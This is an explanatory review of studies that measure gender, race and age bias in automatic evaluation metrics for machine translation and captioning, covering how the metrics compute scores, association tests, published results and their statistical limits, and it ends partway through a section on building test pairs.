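# Social biases in automatic evaluation metrics for generated text: what studies have measured and what they have not

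## How do automatic metrics score text, and when is a score socially biased?

An automatic evaluation metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text, such as a translation or a photo caption. The scored text is called the candidate. Most metrics compare the candidate with a reference, which is a human-written version of the same text, and return one number. Human raters are still better judges, but they are slow and expensive, and developers want a score after every change to a system.

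Metric scores are used both to rank systems and to build them. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition between translation systems. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the entrants by automatic metrics alone until the human evaluation was ready. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that had already used a metric to choose among their own draft translations. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, report that developers also use metric scores to filter training data and as part of training itself. For captions, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, used a metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn high scores. If a metric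 gives a sentence a lower score because the person in it is a woman, each of these uses can pass that preference on to the rankings, the training data or the models themselves.

The older metrics count shared words, which leaves little room for such a preference. Many newer ones compute their scores with a pretrained neural model, and researchers had found social stereotypes in such models well before anyone looked for them in metrics. In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) reasoned that the metrics might have inherited these stereotypes. Whether and how a stereotype can affect the score depends on how the metric calculates it.

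### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram metric counts how many of them the candidate and the reference share. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, measures precision, the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate. According to *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), BLEU matches each n-gram in the reference at most once, penalizes very short candidates, and usually takes a geometric average over n from 1 to 4. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate.

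Take the reference "The nurse said the nurse was tired", which repeats the noun and so gives no gender away. One candidate is "The nurse said she was tired"; the other has "he" in place of "she". Each candidate has six words, and five of them (the, nurse, said, was, tired) have a match in the reference. Unigram precision is 5/6 for both. The reference has seven words, of which five find a partner if each word counts once, so recall is 5/7 for both. The pronoun matches nothing, whichever pronoun it is. Moving to pairs of words does not separate the candidates either, since "said she" and "said he" are equally absent from the reference. (A metric that counts characters, such as chrF, can separate them by a hair, because "he" is also the tail of "the".)

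BLEU does not measure similarity in meaning. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars".

### Matching word vectors

BERTScore replaces exact matching with similarity. It runs both sentences through BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, or through one of BERT's relatives. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, its embedding, which depends on the rest of the sentence. The closeness of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, 1 for vectors that point the same way. The metric then pairs every token greedily with its nearest counterpart in the other sentence:

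Precision P = average, over candidate tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

Recall R = average, over reference tokens, of the highest cosine with any candidate token

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision matches every word of the candidate, including the pronoun, to its nearest neighbour in the reference. Suppose, with cosines invented for illustration, that the five shared words of the nurse sentence each match at 0.95, while "she" matches at 0.70 and "he" at 0.60. Precision is then (5 × 0.95 + 0.70) / 6 = 0.908 for "she" and 0.892 for "he". Recall is nearly the same for both candidates, because each contains every word of the reference. With recall at 0.95, F1 is 0.929 for "she" and 0.920 for "he". The whole gap comes from the pronoun's cosine, which reflects how "nurse" and "she" were used together in the model's training text. The pronoun can also affect the score indirectly.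 Because embeddings depend on context, changing the pronoun slightly shifts the vector of "nurse" in the candidate, and can change how closely the shared words match the reference.

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) gives a real example with the same structure. The reference is "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", and the candidates replace the second "the nurse" with a pronoun. BERTScore gives 72.5 to "she" and 53.4 to "he". Four other model-based metrics also score "she" higher, by between 4.8 and 9.3 points. The paper rescales each metric's scores so that 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest in the test set. BERTScore's 19-point gap is therefore about a fifth of that set's range, and the difference in raw scores may be much smaller.

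Raw BERTScore values fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b is 0.85, a raw gap of 0.01 becomes 0.067. Rescaling keeps candidates in the same order, but the apparent size of a bias depends heavily on which scale a study reports.

Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, treat the comparison as a transport problem. Each word of the candidate holds some weight, with more for rare words, and the metric computes the cheapest way to move all of it onto the words of the reference:

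cost = minimum, over all transport plans F, of the sum of F(i, j) × d(i, j)

Here F(i, j) is the weight moved from candidate word i to reference word j, and d(i, j) is the distance between their embeddings. All of each candidate word's weight must be moved, and each reference word must receive exactly its assigned weight. A smaller total weighted distance gives a higher score. BERTScore matches each token to a single token, whereas MoverScore can split a word's weight among several, which its designers call soft alignment. A pronoun's weight must still be moved to some reference word, and the distance from "she" to "nurse" may be shorter than the distance from "he" to any available word. *BERTScore is Unfair* illustrates one alignment that pairs "she" with "nurse" and "he" with "the".

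### Predicting a rating or a text

BLEURT learns from human ratings how to turn the model's vectors into a score, whereas BERTScore and MoverScore apply a fixed rule. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) feed the reference and the candidate into BERT together and take the vector v of a marker placed before the first word, which summarizes the pair. A linear layer turns v into a predicted rating, Wv + b, and training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the human rating. Because human ratings are scarce, they first train the model on about 6.5 million artificial pairs, made by damaging or paraphrasing Wikipedia sentences, to predict each pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values, among other things. A stereotype can therefore enter the metric through the pretrained model or during the later training to score text.

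PRISM and BARTScore instead ask how probable one text is given the other. The model behind PRISM is a translation system that Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, trained on 39 languages and then set to "translate" from a language into itself. It assigns a probability to each token of the output, given the input and the tokens so far. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

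H(y | x) = (1 / length of y) × sum of log p(next token of y | earlier tokens of y, x)

PRISM averages H(candidate | reference) and H(reference | candidate). Thompson and Post give an example with the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid". An exact copy scores −0.13 on H(candidate | reference), and the fair paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" scores −0.57. Changing Madrid to Berlin lowers the average to −1.06, nearly all of it from the token "Berlin", at −10.34.

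BARTScore does much the same with BART, an off-the-shelf model pretrained to restore damaged text. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) defines the score as a weighted sum, with equal weights, of the log-probabilities BART assigns to the tokens of one text given another. Scoring the candidate given the reference measures precision, scoring the reference given the candidate measures recall, and the average of the two is used as an F-score. Scoring a summary given its source document estimates how faithful the summary is to the source.

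The problem with the nurse example is clearest in probability metrics. If most nurses in the training text are women, "she" is the more probable next word, and a model is right to predict it. But it is a mistake to treat that prediction as a measure of quality, because both pronouns add a detail that the reference does not contain, and the share of women in the profession is no evidence about this particular nurse. Gao and Wan apply the principle to fluency, where "He is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" should score equally well.

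### Scoring without a reference

References cost money too, and one human version cannot cover every good way of putting a thing. A reference-free metric does without them and scores the candidate against the material it came from. For captions this material is the image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, use CLIP, a model that its developers trained on 400 million images and captions from the web so that an image and its own caption receive similar vectors. With c for the caption's vector and v for the image's:

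CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the scores to span 0 to 1, because Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4. When reference captions exist, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine with any of them.

In translation, the same idea is called quality estimation (QE), and the metric receives only the source sentence and its translation. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the two sentences into one input for a multilingual model, blends the vectors from the model's layers, and passes the blended vector at the first position through a small neural network that outputs the score. Training uses about 657,000 human-rated translations from WMT, references included, and then ratings with the source and translation only. A scaled-up version, described in *Scaling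 up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023), ranked first among multilingual entries in every task of the following year's contest. PRISM also has a QE version, which computes the probability of the translation given the source. More recently, researchers have prompted general-purpose language models to write out a score.

| Metric | Compares the candidate with | Pretrained model | Trained on human ratings |
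|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | reference | none | no |
| BERTScore, MoverScore | reference | BERT or a relative | no |
| BLEURT | reference | BERT | yes |
| PRISM | reference, or source in its QE version | multilingual translation model | no |
| BARTScore | reference or source | BART | no |
| CLIPScore | image | CLIP | no |
| CometKiwi | source sentence | multilingual relatives of BERT | yes |

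The second column matters most for the study of bias. A reference can give the metric the right answer, including whether the person is a man or a woman. In quality estimation (QE), that information has to come from the source, which may not contain it. English "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, while Italian requires a choice between "infermiera" (feminine) and "infermiere" (masculine). To compare the two Italian versions, a QE metric can use only the English sentence and whatever associations its model has learned.

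### How researchers judge a metric

Researchers evaluate the metrics themselves, which is called meta-evaluation, by collecting human ratings of many candidates and computing how well the metric's scores agree with them. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how consistently they rise together. Kendall's tau is roughly the share of pairs that the metric orders as the raters do, minus the share that it orders the other way. Researchers can compute agreement sentence by sentence, or average each system's scores first and then compare the systems. The WMT organisers have run contests that compare metrics in this way for years.

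Model-based metrics became popular through these contests. On WMT's 2017 translations into English, Sellam and colleagues report an average sentence-level Kendall's tau of 0.32 for BLEU, 0.58 for BERTScore with its better model, and 0.63 for BLEURT. On a standard set of expert caption ratings, Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore, which uses no references, agreed with people better than every reference-based metric they compared (0.512, against 0.501 for the best). Adding references raised the figure to 0.530. Thompson and Post likewise found that PRISM did substantially better with a human reference than with the source. References still seem to help in translation, as the findings of WMT's 2025 contest, cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), have "references still help" in their title.

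High agreement with raters is poor evidence that a metric is free of social bias, though. Suppose a metric lowers the score of every sentence in the feminine by a small, fixed amount. If all the systems being compared use the feminine in the same places, they lose equally and their ranking does not change. A system that uses the feminine more often than the others, perhaps correctly, loses more. Correlation also averages over the whole test set, so a fault that affects a few sentences in a hundred will barely change it. And if the raters prefer the masculine form, a metric trained on their ratings gains agreement by reproducing that preference.

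### Two criteria of bias

A test for bias therefore needs a standard other than agreement with raters. The question here is whether the metric is biased, whereas many studies use automatic scores to measure bias in a generator, the system that writes the text. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, found that a captioning model got the person's gender wrong in 6.3 per cent of cases on their images. Testing the metric CLIPScore would instead mean checking whether it gives the caption with the right gender a higher score than the one with the wrong gender.

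Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and sorted their fairness measures under two notions. These measures, which they call "fairness metrics", assess classifiers and similar systems rather than scoring text as BLEU and its successors do. Counterfactual fairness requires a system to treat versions of one sentence, such as "I like Anna" and "I like Adam", the same way. Group fairness compares performance across sets of examples, such as accuracy on all sentences about women and on all sentences about men. Tests of quality metrics draw on both notions, and which one fits depends on whether the input specifies the person's group.

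If the input does not indicate a person's group, changing the word that marks the group should not change the score. This criterion applies counterfactual fairness to scores. *BERTScore is Unfair* uses it in requiring identical scores for the two nurse candidates, and it matches the first of two conditions that Zaranis and colleagues set for QE metrics. The tests use minimal pairs, texts that differ only in the words marking the group, so that no other difference between the texts can explain a gap in scores. The input, including any reference, must also leave the group unspecified. If the reference said "he" and the source did not specify gender, the candidate with "she" would lose points because of the reference writer's choice, and the gap would show little about the metric.

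A metric can break this criterion without consistently favouring stereotypes. It might score "she" higher in half of the pairs and "he" higher in the other half, with no pattern. The absolute difference, which averages the size of the gaps regardless of direction, would count all of these gaps. The stereotypical difference keeps the sign, so gaps towards and against the stereotype would cancel, leaving it near zero. *BERTScore is Unfair* uses the absolute difference as its main measure, arguing that each individual candidate in such pairs is still treated unfairly. This is defensible, but a large absolute difference does not by itself show that a metric leans towards stereotypes.

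When the input specifies the group, the metric should score the correct form higher, and should do so equally often for each group. For example, "The nurse said he was tired" calls for the masculine "infermiere" in Italian, not the feminine "infermiera". For each profession, activity or object, Qiu and colleagues compute how often a metric scores the caption with the correct gender above the one with the wrong gender, separately for pictures of women and of men. Zaranis and colleagues divide the error rate on feminine sources by the error rate on masculine ones. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio of 2 means the metric errs twice as often on feminine sources.

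A ratio of 2 can stand for error rates of 2 and 1 per cent or of 40 and 20 per cent, and Czarnowska and colleagues warn that relative measures are misleading when a study does not report the underlying rates. Qiu and colleagues call a concept biased when the gap in accuracy between women and men is statistically significant. A significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be large, since with enough images even a small gap will be statistically significant.

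A metric that ignores gender can fully satisfy the first criterion and still fail the second. It would give both sentences in every minimal pair the same score, as unigram overlap did for the nurse, so it would never score the right form higher. This failure would not show up in the parity measures because it is the same for women and men. Zaranis and colleagues count a tie as an error, so the metric would have an error rate of 100 per cent for each gender and a ratio of exactly 1. Under the formula of Qiu and colleagues, its accuracy would be zero for both, again with no gap. An error-rate ratio therefore means little without the total error rate. Similarly, a repair that simply erased gender from a metric's vectors would make it succeed on ambiguous sentences but fail on clear ones.

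N-gram metrics have this limitation only when the reference doesn't state the person's gender. In Qiu and colleagues' captioning test, the reference for a picture of a female doctor is "a photo of a woman who is a doctor". The candidate with "woman" shares one more word with the reference than the candidate with "man", and the n-gram metric CIDEr scores them 0.61 and 0.33 respectively. All five n-gram metrics in the study rank every such pair correctly, for both genders, because the reference states the gender, whereas CLIPScore must rely on the picture.

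## Do metrics show the stereotypes that word-association tests find in embeddings?

Gao and Wan first tested metrics on inputs much simpler than translations or captions. They adapted tests that other researchers had designed for word embeddings. These tests check, for example, whether men's names are closer to career words than women's names are. Gao and Wan replaced the similarity between two vectors with the score a metric gives to two texts.

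### Association tests for words and sentences

Word-association tests for embeddings are based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they pair concepts. People respond faster when they find the two concepts similar, such as flowers and pleasant words, than when they find them different, such as insects and pleasant words. Psychologists use the difference in speed to measure association.

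Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the reaction time with the cosine between two word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four lists of words. Two lists hold the targets, for example men's names and women's names. The other two hold the attributes, for example career words ("executive", "professional") and family words ("home", "parents"). Each name receives a score:

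association of a name = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

WEAT then compares the average for the men's names with the average for the women's. A positive difference means the men's names lean further towards career words than the women's names.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and were learned from 840 billion tokens of web text. All ten effects were in the expected direction. On WEAT's scale, which has a maximum of 2, the effect was 1.50 for associating flowers more than insects with pleasant words, 1.81 for men's names with careers, and 1.21 for young people's names with pleasant words. It was between 1.28 and 1.50 in three tests that paired European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones.

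The vectors also reflect facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's word and female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women among American workers in that occupation. WEAT cannot distinguish a prejudice from an accurate statistic, but a metric should not give text a higher score for matching either one.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends word-association tests to sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into "semantically bleached" templates, which add almost no meaning, such as "This is Amy", "Amy is here" and "The person's name is Amy", and compares the vectors of whole sentences. The paper also includes versions of the older tests that replace names with group terms such as "woman", or group terms with names.

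May and colleagues added two stereotypes that single words capture poorly. One portrays Black women as loud and angry. The test for it compares names such as Allison and Emily with names such as Ebony and Latisha, and traits such as "calm" and "friendly" with traits such as "loud" and "argumentative". The other is a double bind that psychologists have documented for women in jobs seen as male. People rate these women as less competent when their success is uncertain and less likeable when it is clear. The tests for the double bind use sentences with meaningful content, matching "Amy is an engineer" with "The engineer is competent", and "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills" with "The engineer is likable".

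### Replacing the cosine with a metric's score

A metric takes two texts and returns a number, and an association test needs nothing more. Gao and Wan enter one word or sentence as the candidate and another as the reference. Some metrics give a different score when the two change places, so they average both orders:

S(x, y) = ½ × [M(x, y) + M(y, x)]

M(x, y) is the metric's score for candidate x with reference y. Let X be the career words, Y the family words, A the men's names and B the women's names. The rest of the test is then:

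r(t, A, B) = average of S(t, a) over the names in A − average of S(t, b) over the names in B

s = sum of r over X − sum of r over Y

p = share of all splits of the words into two equal halves that give an s at least as large as the real one

d = (mean of r over X − mean of r over Y) / standard deviation of r over X and Y together

The association r is positive for a word that scores higher with men's names. The p-value comes from a permutation test. If the labels "career" and "family" made no difference, a random split of the same words would often produce an s as large as the real one. Gao and Wan sample the possible splits at random when there are more than 100,000. The effect size d is the gap between the two lists divided by the spread among words.

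The formula for d in Gao and Wan's paper has r(t, X, Y) in the denominator instead of r(t, A, B), almost certainly because of a misprint. Taken literally, the denominator would measure how much closer each word scores to the career words than to the family words, which has nothing to do with gender. Gao and Wan state that their effect size is the same as WEAT's, and Caliskan and colleagues use the same association in both the numerator and the denominator. The results also fit WEAT's formula. With lists of equal length, it keeps d between −2 and 2, a limit the misprinted version lacks, and the effects that Gao and Wan report for the model-based metrics run from −1.25 to 1.73.

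In an invented example, two career words have r values of 0.06 and 0.02, and two family words have −0.03 and −0.05. The means are 0.04 and −0.04, so the gap is 0.08. May and colleagues specify the sample standard deviation in their supplementary materials. For these four values it is about 0.050, so d is about 1.6. There are six ways to divide four words into a first and a second pair, and only the real division gives an s as large as 0.16, so p is 1/6. With four words, p cannot fall below 1/6, however wide the gap.

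Multiplying every score by 100 would increase the gap from 0.08 to 8 points and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the effect size d would still be 1.6. An effect size of 1.6 could therefore come from a gap in the fourth decimal place or from one large enough to reorder a ranking.

The value of d also does not show which group gets the higher scores. Subtracting 0.07 from each value in the example gives −0.01 and −0.05 for the career words and −0.10 and −0.12 for the family words. Every word now scores higher with women's names, but d and p have not changed. The test detects only that this advantage is smaller for the career words.

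### Results for gender, race and age

Gao and Wan ran 38 tests, counting word and sentence versions separately. The table gives the effect size d for the four best-known model-based metrics, with word-level results before the slash and results for bleached sentences after it. Positive values agree with the stereotype, and an asterisk marks p ≤ 0.01. The three race tests all pair European American names with pleasant words but use different lists. The list lengths, given per side, come from Caliskan and colleagues.

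| Stereotype tested | BARTScore | BLEURT | BERTScore | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and careers, names | 1.06 / 0.96* | −0.82 / 1.23* | −0.17 / 0.37 | 1.60* / 1.17* |
| Men and careers, group terms | 0.52 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.17 |
| Men and maths, names | 1.42* / 1.69* | −0.23 / 1.30* | 0.12 / 0.91* | −0.13 / 1.08* |
| Men and maths, group terms | 0.73 / 0.92* | 0.27 / 0.81* | 0.19 / 0.10 | 1.33* / 0.03 |
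| Men and science, names | 1.19* / 1.51* | −0.53 / 0.74* | 0.56 / 0.58* | 0.40 / 1.07* |
| Men and science, group terms | 0.39 / 0.82* | −0.03 / 0.35 | 0.69 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.61* |
| Race, 32 names, 25 attributes | 0.15 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.68* | 1.54* / 0.11 | 1.30* / −0.08 |
| Race, 16 names, 25 attributes | 0.39 / 0.32* | 0.96* / 0.54* | 1.73* / 0.09 | 1.41* / −0.11 |
| Race, 16 names, 8 attributes | −0.08 / 0.81* | 0.38 / 0.47* | 1.47* / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.07 |
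| Young people and pleasantness | −0.26 / 0.70* | 0.94 / 1.14* | 1.08 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| "Angry Black woman", names | 0.61 / 0.18 | 1.22* / 0.44* | 1.70* / 0.71* | 1.23* / −0.19 |
| "Angry Black woman", group terms | 1.03 / 1.38* | −0.03 / 0.79* | −0.44 / 0.28 | 1.34 / 0.82* |
| Men and competence, names | 0.62 / 0.73* | −1.09 / 0.86* | 0.05 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.15 |
| Men and likeability, names | 0.20 / 0.52* | −1.25 / −0.12 | 0.27 / −0.07 | −0.45 / −0.17 |

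Most of the significant gender effects come from sentences with names. In the maths and science tests, all four metrics show a significant effect for these sentences, and BARTScore's is the largest each time. On race, BERTScore shows large effects for single names but almost none for names in sentences, while BLEURT's effects for sentences are moderate but significant in all three tests. Only BARTScore and BLEURT show significant age effects, and only for sentences. Every metric shows the "angry Black woman" stereotype in at least one version of the test.

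Among these four metrics, only BLEURT stands out on the double-bind sentences with real content, which the table leaves out. It shows significant effects for both competence (1.72) and likeability (1.65). The competence effect also appears in bleached sentences (0.86), so it may have little to do with the engineering context. BLEURT links women with unlikeable traits only when the sentences describe a highly skilled engineer (the likeability effect in bleached sentences is −0.12), as the double bind predicts. But the test uses eight names on each side and a single template, and none of the other three metrics repeats the finding at a significant level.

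Besides these four, Gao and Wan's main results cover Word Mover's Distance, embedding average and METEOR. Word Mover's Distance is a forerunner of MoverScore that uses one fixed vector per word. Embedding average compares the mean word vectors of two texts, and METEOR counts shared words but accepts synonyms and other forms of a word. Two of the stereotype pairs, flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons, are not about people. In the 34 tests about people, results are significant in 16 for BLEURT, 15 each for BARTScore and Word Mover's Distance, 10 for MoverScore, 8 for BERTScore, 5 for embedding average and none for METEOR.

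Sentence-level tests produced 13 of BARTScore's 15 significant results and 13 of BLEURT's 16. In the tests about people, BERTScore had four significant results with words and four with sentences, and the word-level effects were larger, although Gao and Wan describe it as following the same pattern as the other two metrics.

Part of the difference between word and sentence tests arises because the sentence tests count more items. SEAT turns each name into eight sentences, so eight names become 64 items, and the permutation test treats these as if they were independent observations. An effect of 0.5 is far from significant with eight items on each side but clearly significant with 64. This is how BERTScore's effect of 0.30 in a sentence test of race with group terms can be significant while MoverScore's 1.34 for the "angry Black woman" terms is not. May and colleagues found the same pattern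 in sentence encoders: sentences gave more significant results, while single words gave larger effects.

(The missing asterisk on the 1.34 also bears on the paper's notation. As written, the formulas shuffle the attributes, while WEAT shuffles the targets. May and colleagues' lists have 18 traits on each side, and with that many items an effect of 1.34 would be highly significant. Gao and Wan's program probably shuffled the much shorter list of group terms, as WEAT would. The gap in the numerator of d is the same either way, but the spread and the p-value are not.)

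### The same stereotype with different words

BLEURT, MoverScore and BARTScore show a significant sentence-level association between men and careers when the test uses names such as "John" and "Paul", but not when it uses group terms such as "man" and "boy". The effect is 1.23 with names and 0.27 with group terms for BLEURT, 1.17 and 0.17 for MoverScore, and 0.96 and 0.05 for BARTScore. A stable association should not depend much on this choice of words. Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so a test with names may pick up associations that have little to do with gender. It is also possible that group terms are the poorer instrument, and these results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

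With the same names, BLEURT's career effect also changes sign, from −0.82 for single words to 1.23 for sentences. Single words are unusual input for a metric that learned from full sentences, which may be a reason to trust the sentence results more, but comparing "This is Amy" with "This is a home" is unusual too.

The second and third race tests allow a closer comparison because they use the same 16 names per group and differ only in their pleasant and unpleasant words. With the shorter word list, MoverScore's word-level effect falls from 1.41 to 0.20, while BARTScore's sentence-level effect rises from 0.32 to 0.81. In the first test, which uses more names, BARTScore's sentence-level effect is 0.04. A researcher who ran only one of the three tests could have called BARTScore almost neutral on race or strongly biased, depending on the test.

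May and colleagues found the same problem when they applied SEAT to sentence encoders. BERT linked maths rather than the arts with men (p = 0.00001), but the near-identical test for science gave p = 0.14. With another encoder, ELMo, the evidence on race grew stronger as the word lists grew shorter, although longer lists should make an effect easier to detect. May and colleagues concluded that the lists do not represent coherent concepts to the encoders, so a result may not extend to other names or other pleasant words. For the same reason, Gao and Wan's results support statements about particular lists better than a general statement such as "BARTScore is biased against African Americans".

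### Why BLEU and ROUGE score zero

Nearly all the effects for BLEU and ROUGE are exactly or almost zero. When the inputs are single words, neither "Amy" nor "John" overlaps with "executive", so every score and every r is 0. Strictly, d is then zero divided by zero, though the published table gives it as 0.00. Sentences do share words, such as "This is", but every name appears in the same templates, so the overlap is the same for men and women. The small nonzero effects probably come from grammar, as when one word takes "a" and another takes "an".

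METEOR's effects can be further from zero because it also matches synonyms and word forms. Its largest effect, −0.93 in the careers test with group terms, runs against the stereotype and is not significant. Gao and Wan found one significant effect across BLEU, ROUGE and two metrics made for captions. It was 0.56, for the caption metric SPICE in the science test with group terms.

The zeros result from the test's design, in which a person's name or group term never appears in both texts. In ordinary use, such words very often appear in both. If a reference writer uses "he" for every doctor, that habit then affects BLEU's scores in a way an association test cannot detect.

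### Reasons for caution

Gao and Wan's main results include 266 comparisons (seven metrics on 38 tests each), and they mention no correction for multiple comparisons. At a threshold of 0.01, chance would produce two or three significant results. They found 88, of which 69 concern people. The word tests are a better guide than the sentence tests, which overstate the number of independent observations. Of the 112 word-test comparisons about people, 19 are significant, where chance would produce about one. The tests share words and so are not independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole set.

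Individual results are less secure. May and colleagues adjusted their own p-values with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests rises. For 266 tests, the smallest p-value must be below roughly 1 in 26,600. The word-level career test uses two lists of eight words, which can be split in only 12,870 ways, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 1 in 12,870, too high to pass the method's first threshold.

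Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that when each list contains a single word, WEAT's effect size always takes its largest possible value in one direction or the other, no matter how small the difference in association. They also showed that changing the attribute words can reverse the result. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman".

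They also prove that, for GloVe and similar embeddings, WEAT can find a bias in a neutral word merely because one attribute is more common than the other. This proof depends on the geometry of those embeddings, so it does not apply directly to BARTScore, which works with probabilities. The objections about word choice and about an effect size with no fixed scale apply fully to metrics.

In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) object that WEAT averages each word's similarities over a whole list and then treats the average as a single exact observation, which hides how much the individual pairs vary. In their simulations, data with no bias of the intended kind easily produced similar results. Gao and Wan's r is the same sort of average. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also criticize the lack of neutral control words, and Gao and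 Wan's tests have none. Without them, nobody can tell whether a gap between career and family words is larger than the gap between two arbitrary lists, such as kitchen utensils and weather terms.

A result near zero is not evidence that a metric is fair. Gao and Wan say their tests cannot prove a metric free of bias, and May and colleagues say the same of SEAT. In May and colleagues' sentence tests with names, for example, BERT had effects close to zero for careers (0.08) and race (0.05), and −0.17 for the "angry Black woman" stereotype. But BERTScore reached 0.71 for that stereotype and MoverScore reached 1.17 for careers, and both metrics use BERT or related models. SEAT used one summary vector per sentence, whereas these metrics compare sentences token by token, so SEAT missed associations in the encoder that affect the metrics' scores. The p-value is also one-sided, so BLEURT's −1.25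 for likeability, a large effect in the opposite direction to the stereotype, cannot count as significant.

The main doubt about association tests is whether they predict bias in systems in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with the bias of finished applications across several tasks and languages. It found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent.

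*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) qualified this result by repeating the comparison with word lists drawn from the application tests. WEAT then correlated moderately to highly with gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but little or not at all with bias in detecting hate speech. When WEAT was 0, the pronoun systems still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

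Findings on other tests of a model's internal bias are just as mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies, while a test built on stereotyped sentences correlated less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation between one internal measure and application bias, but it vanished when the researchers computed the internal measure on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that such measures can give conflicting results, and can change while a system's behaviour stays the same.

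Gao and Wan's tests are closer to real use than WEAT because they examine the scores a metric gives rather than the vectors inside it. But their test pairs, such as "This is Amy" and "This is a home", don't resemble the text people use BLEURT to grade. In a real caption, most words match or fail to match the reference for reasons unrelated to gender, so a single name or pronoun may hardly affect the score. Gao and Wan acknowledge that the effect of these associations on real evaluations remains unclear, and they went on to look for an effect by swapping the gender words in existing captions and summaries.

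## Do metrics favour the stereotyped wording when the reference names no group?

*BERTScore is Unfair* reports a more realistic test, in which the metric does its usual task of comparing a full sentence with a reference. Each reference mentions a person without stating the person's group. The two candidate sentences differ only in the group they name or imply, which fits a stereotype in one and goes against it in the other, so a fair metric would score them equally.

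### Turning older datasets into candidates and references

For gender, the researchers took their candidates from WinoBias, a dataset that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* to test programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. (This is not the Zhao who designed MoverScore.) Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and then refers to one of them with a pronoun, as in "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because she needed a desk". A second version of the sentence replaces "she" with "he".

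The stereotyped pronoun for an occupation is the one that matches the majority of its workers in American labour statistics. Women make up 72 per cent of clerks and 2 per cent of carpenters, so the stereotyped pronoun is "she" for a clerk and "he" for a carpenter. Some of the 40 occupations are close to evenly split. Managers (43 per cent women) and salespeople (48) count as male, and editors (52) as female, although few people would say that a female manager breaks a stereotype.

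The twin sentences are the two candidates. To make the reference, the Fudan researchers replaced the pronoun with the noun it stands for, so the sentence ends "because the clerk needed a desk". This gave them 396 pairs for gender.

Pairs for the other five attributes come from *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020). Crowdworkers in the United States each wrote sentences that express or violate a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. They then copied each sentence and changed only the words that identify the group, so that it described an advantaged one. In one pair about age, a speaker at the beach complains of "gross old people" in one sentence and "gross young people" in the other. Five other workers checked each pair, and 1,508 of the original 2,000 remained.

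These sentences have no pronoun to replace with a noun, so the Fudan researchers used rules to neutralize them. If the group word was an adjective, they dropped it: "old people put on weight" became "people put on weight". If the sentence needed the word, they replaced it with a broader one, such as "people" for "babies" or "house" for "apartment". When neither worked, they made the phrase vaguer, for example by changing "because he was so tall" to "because of him".

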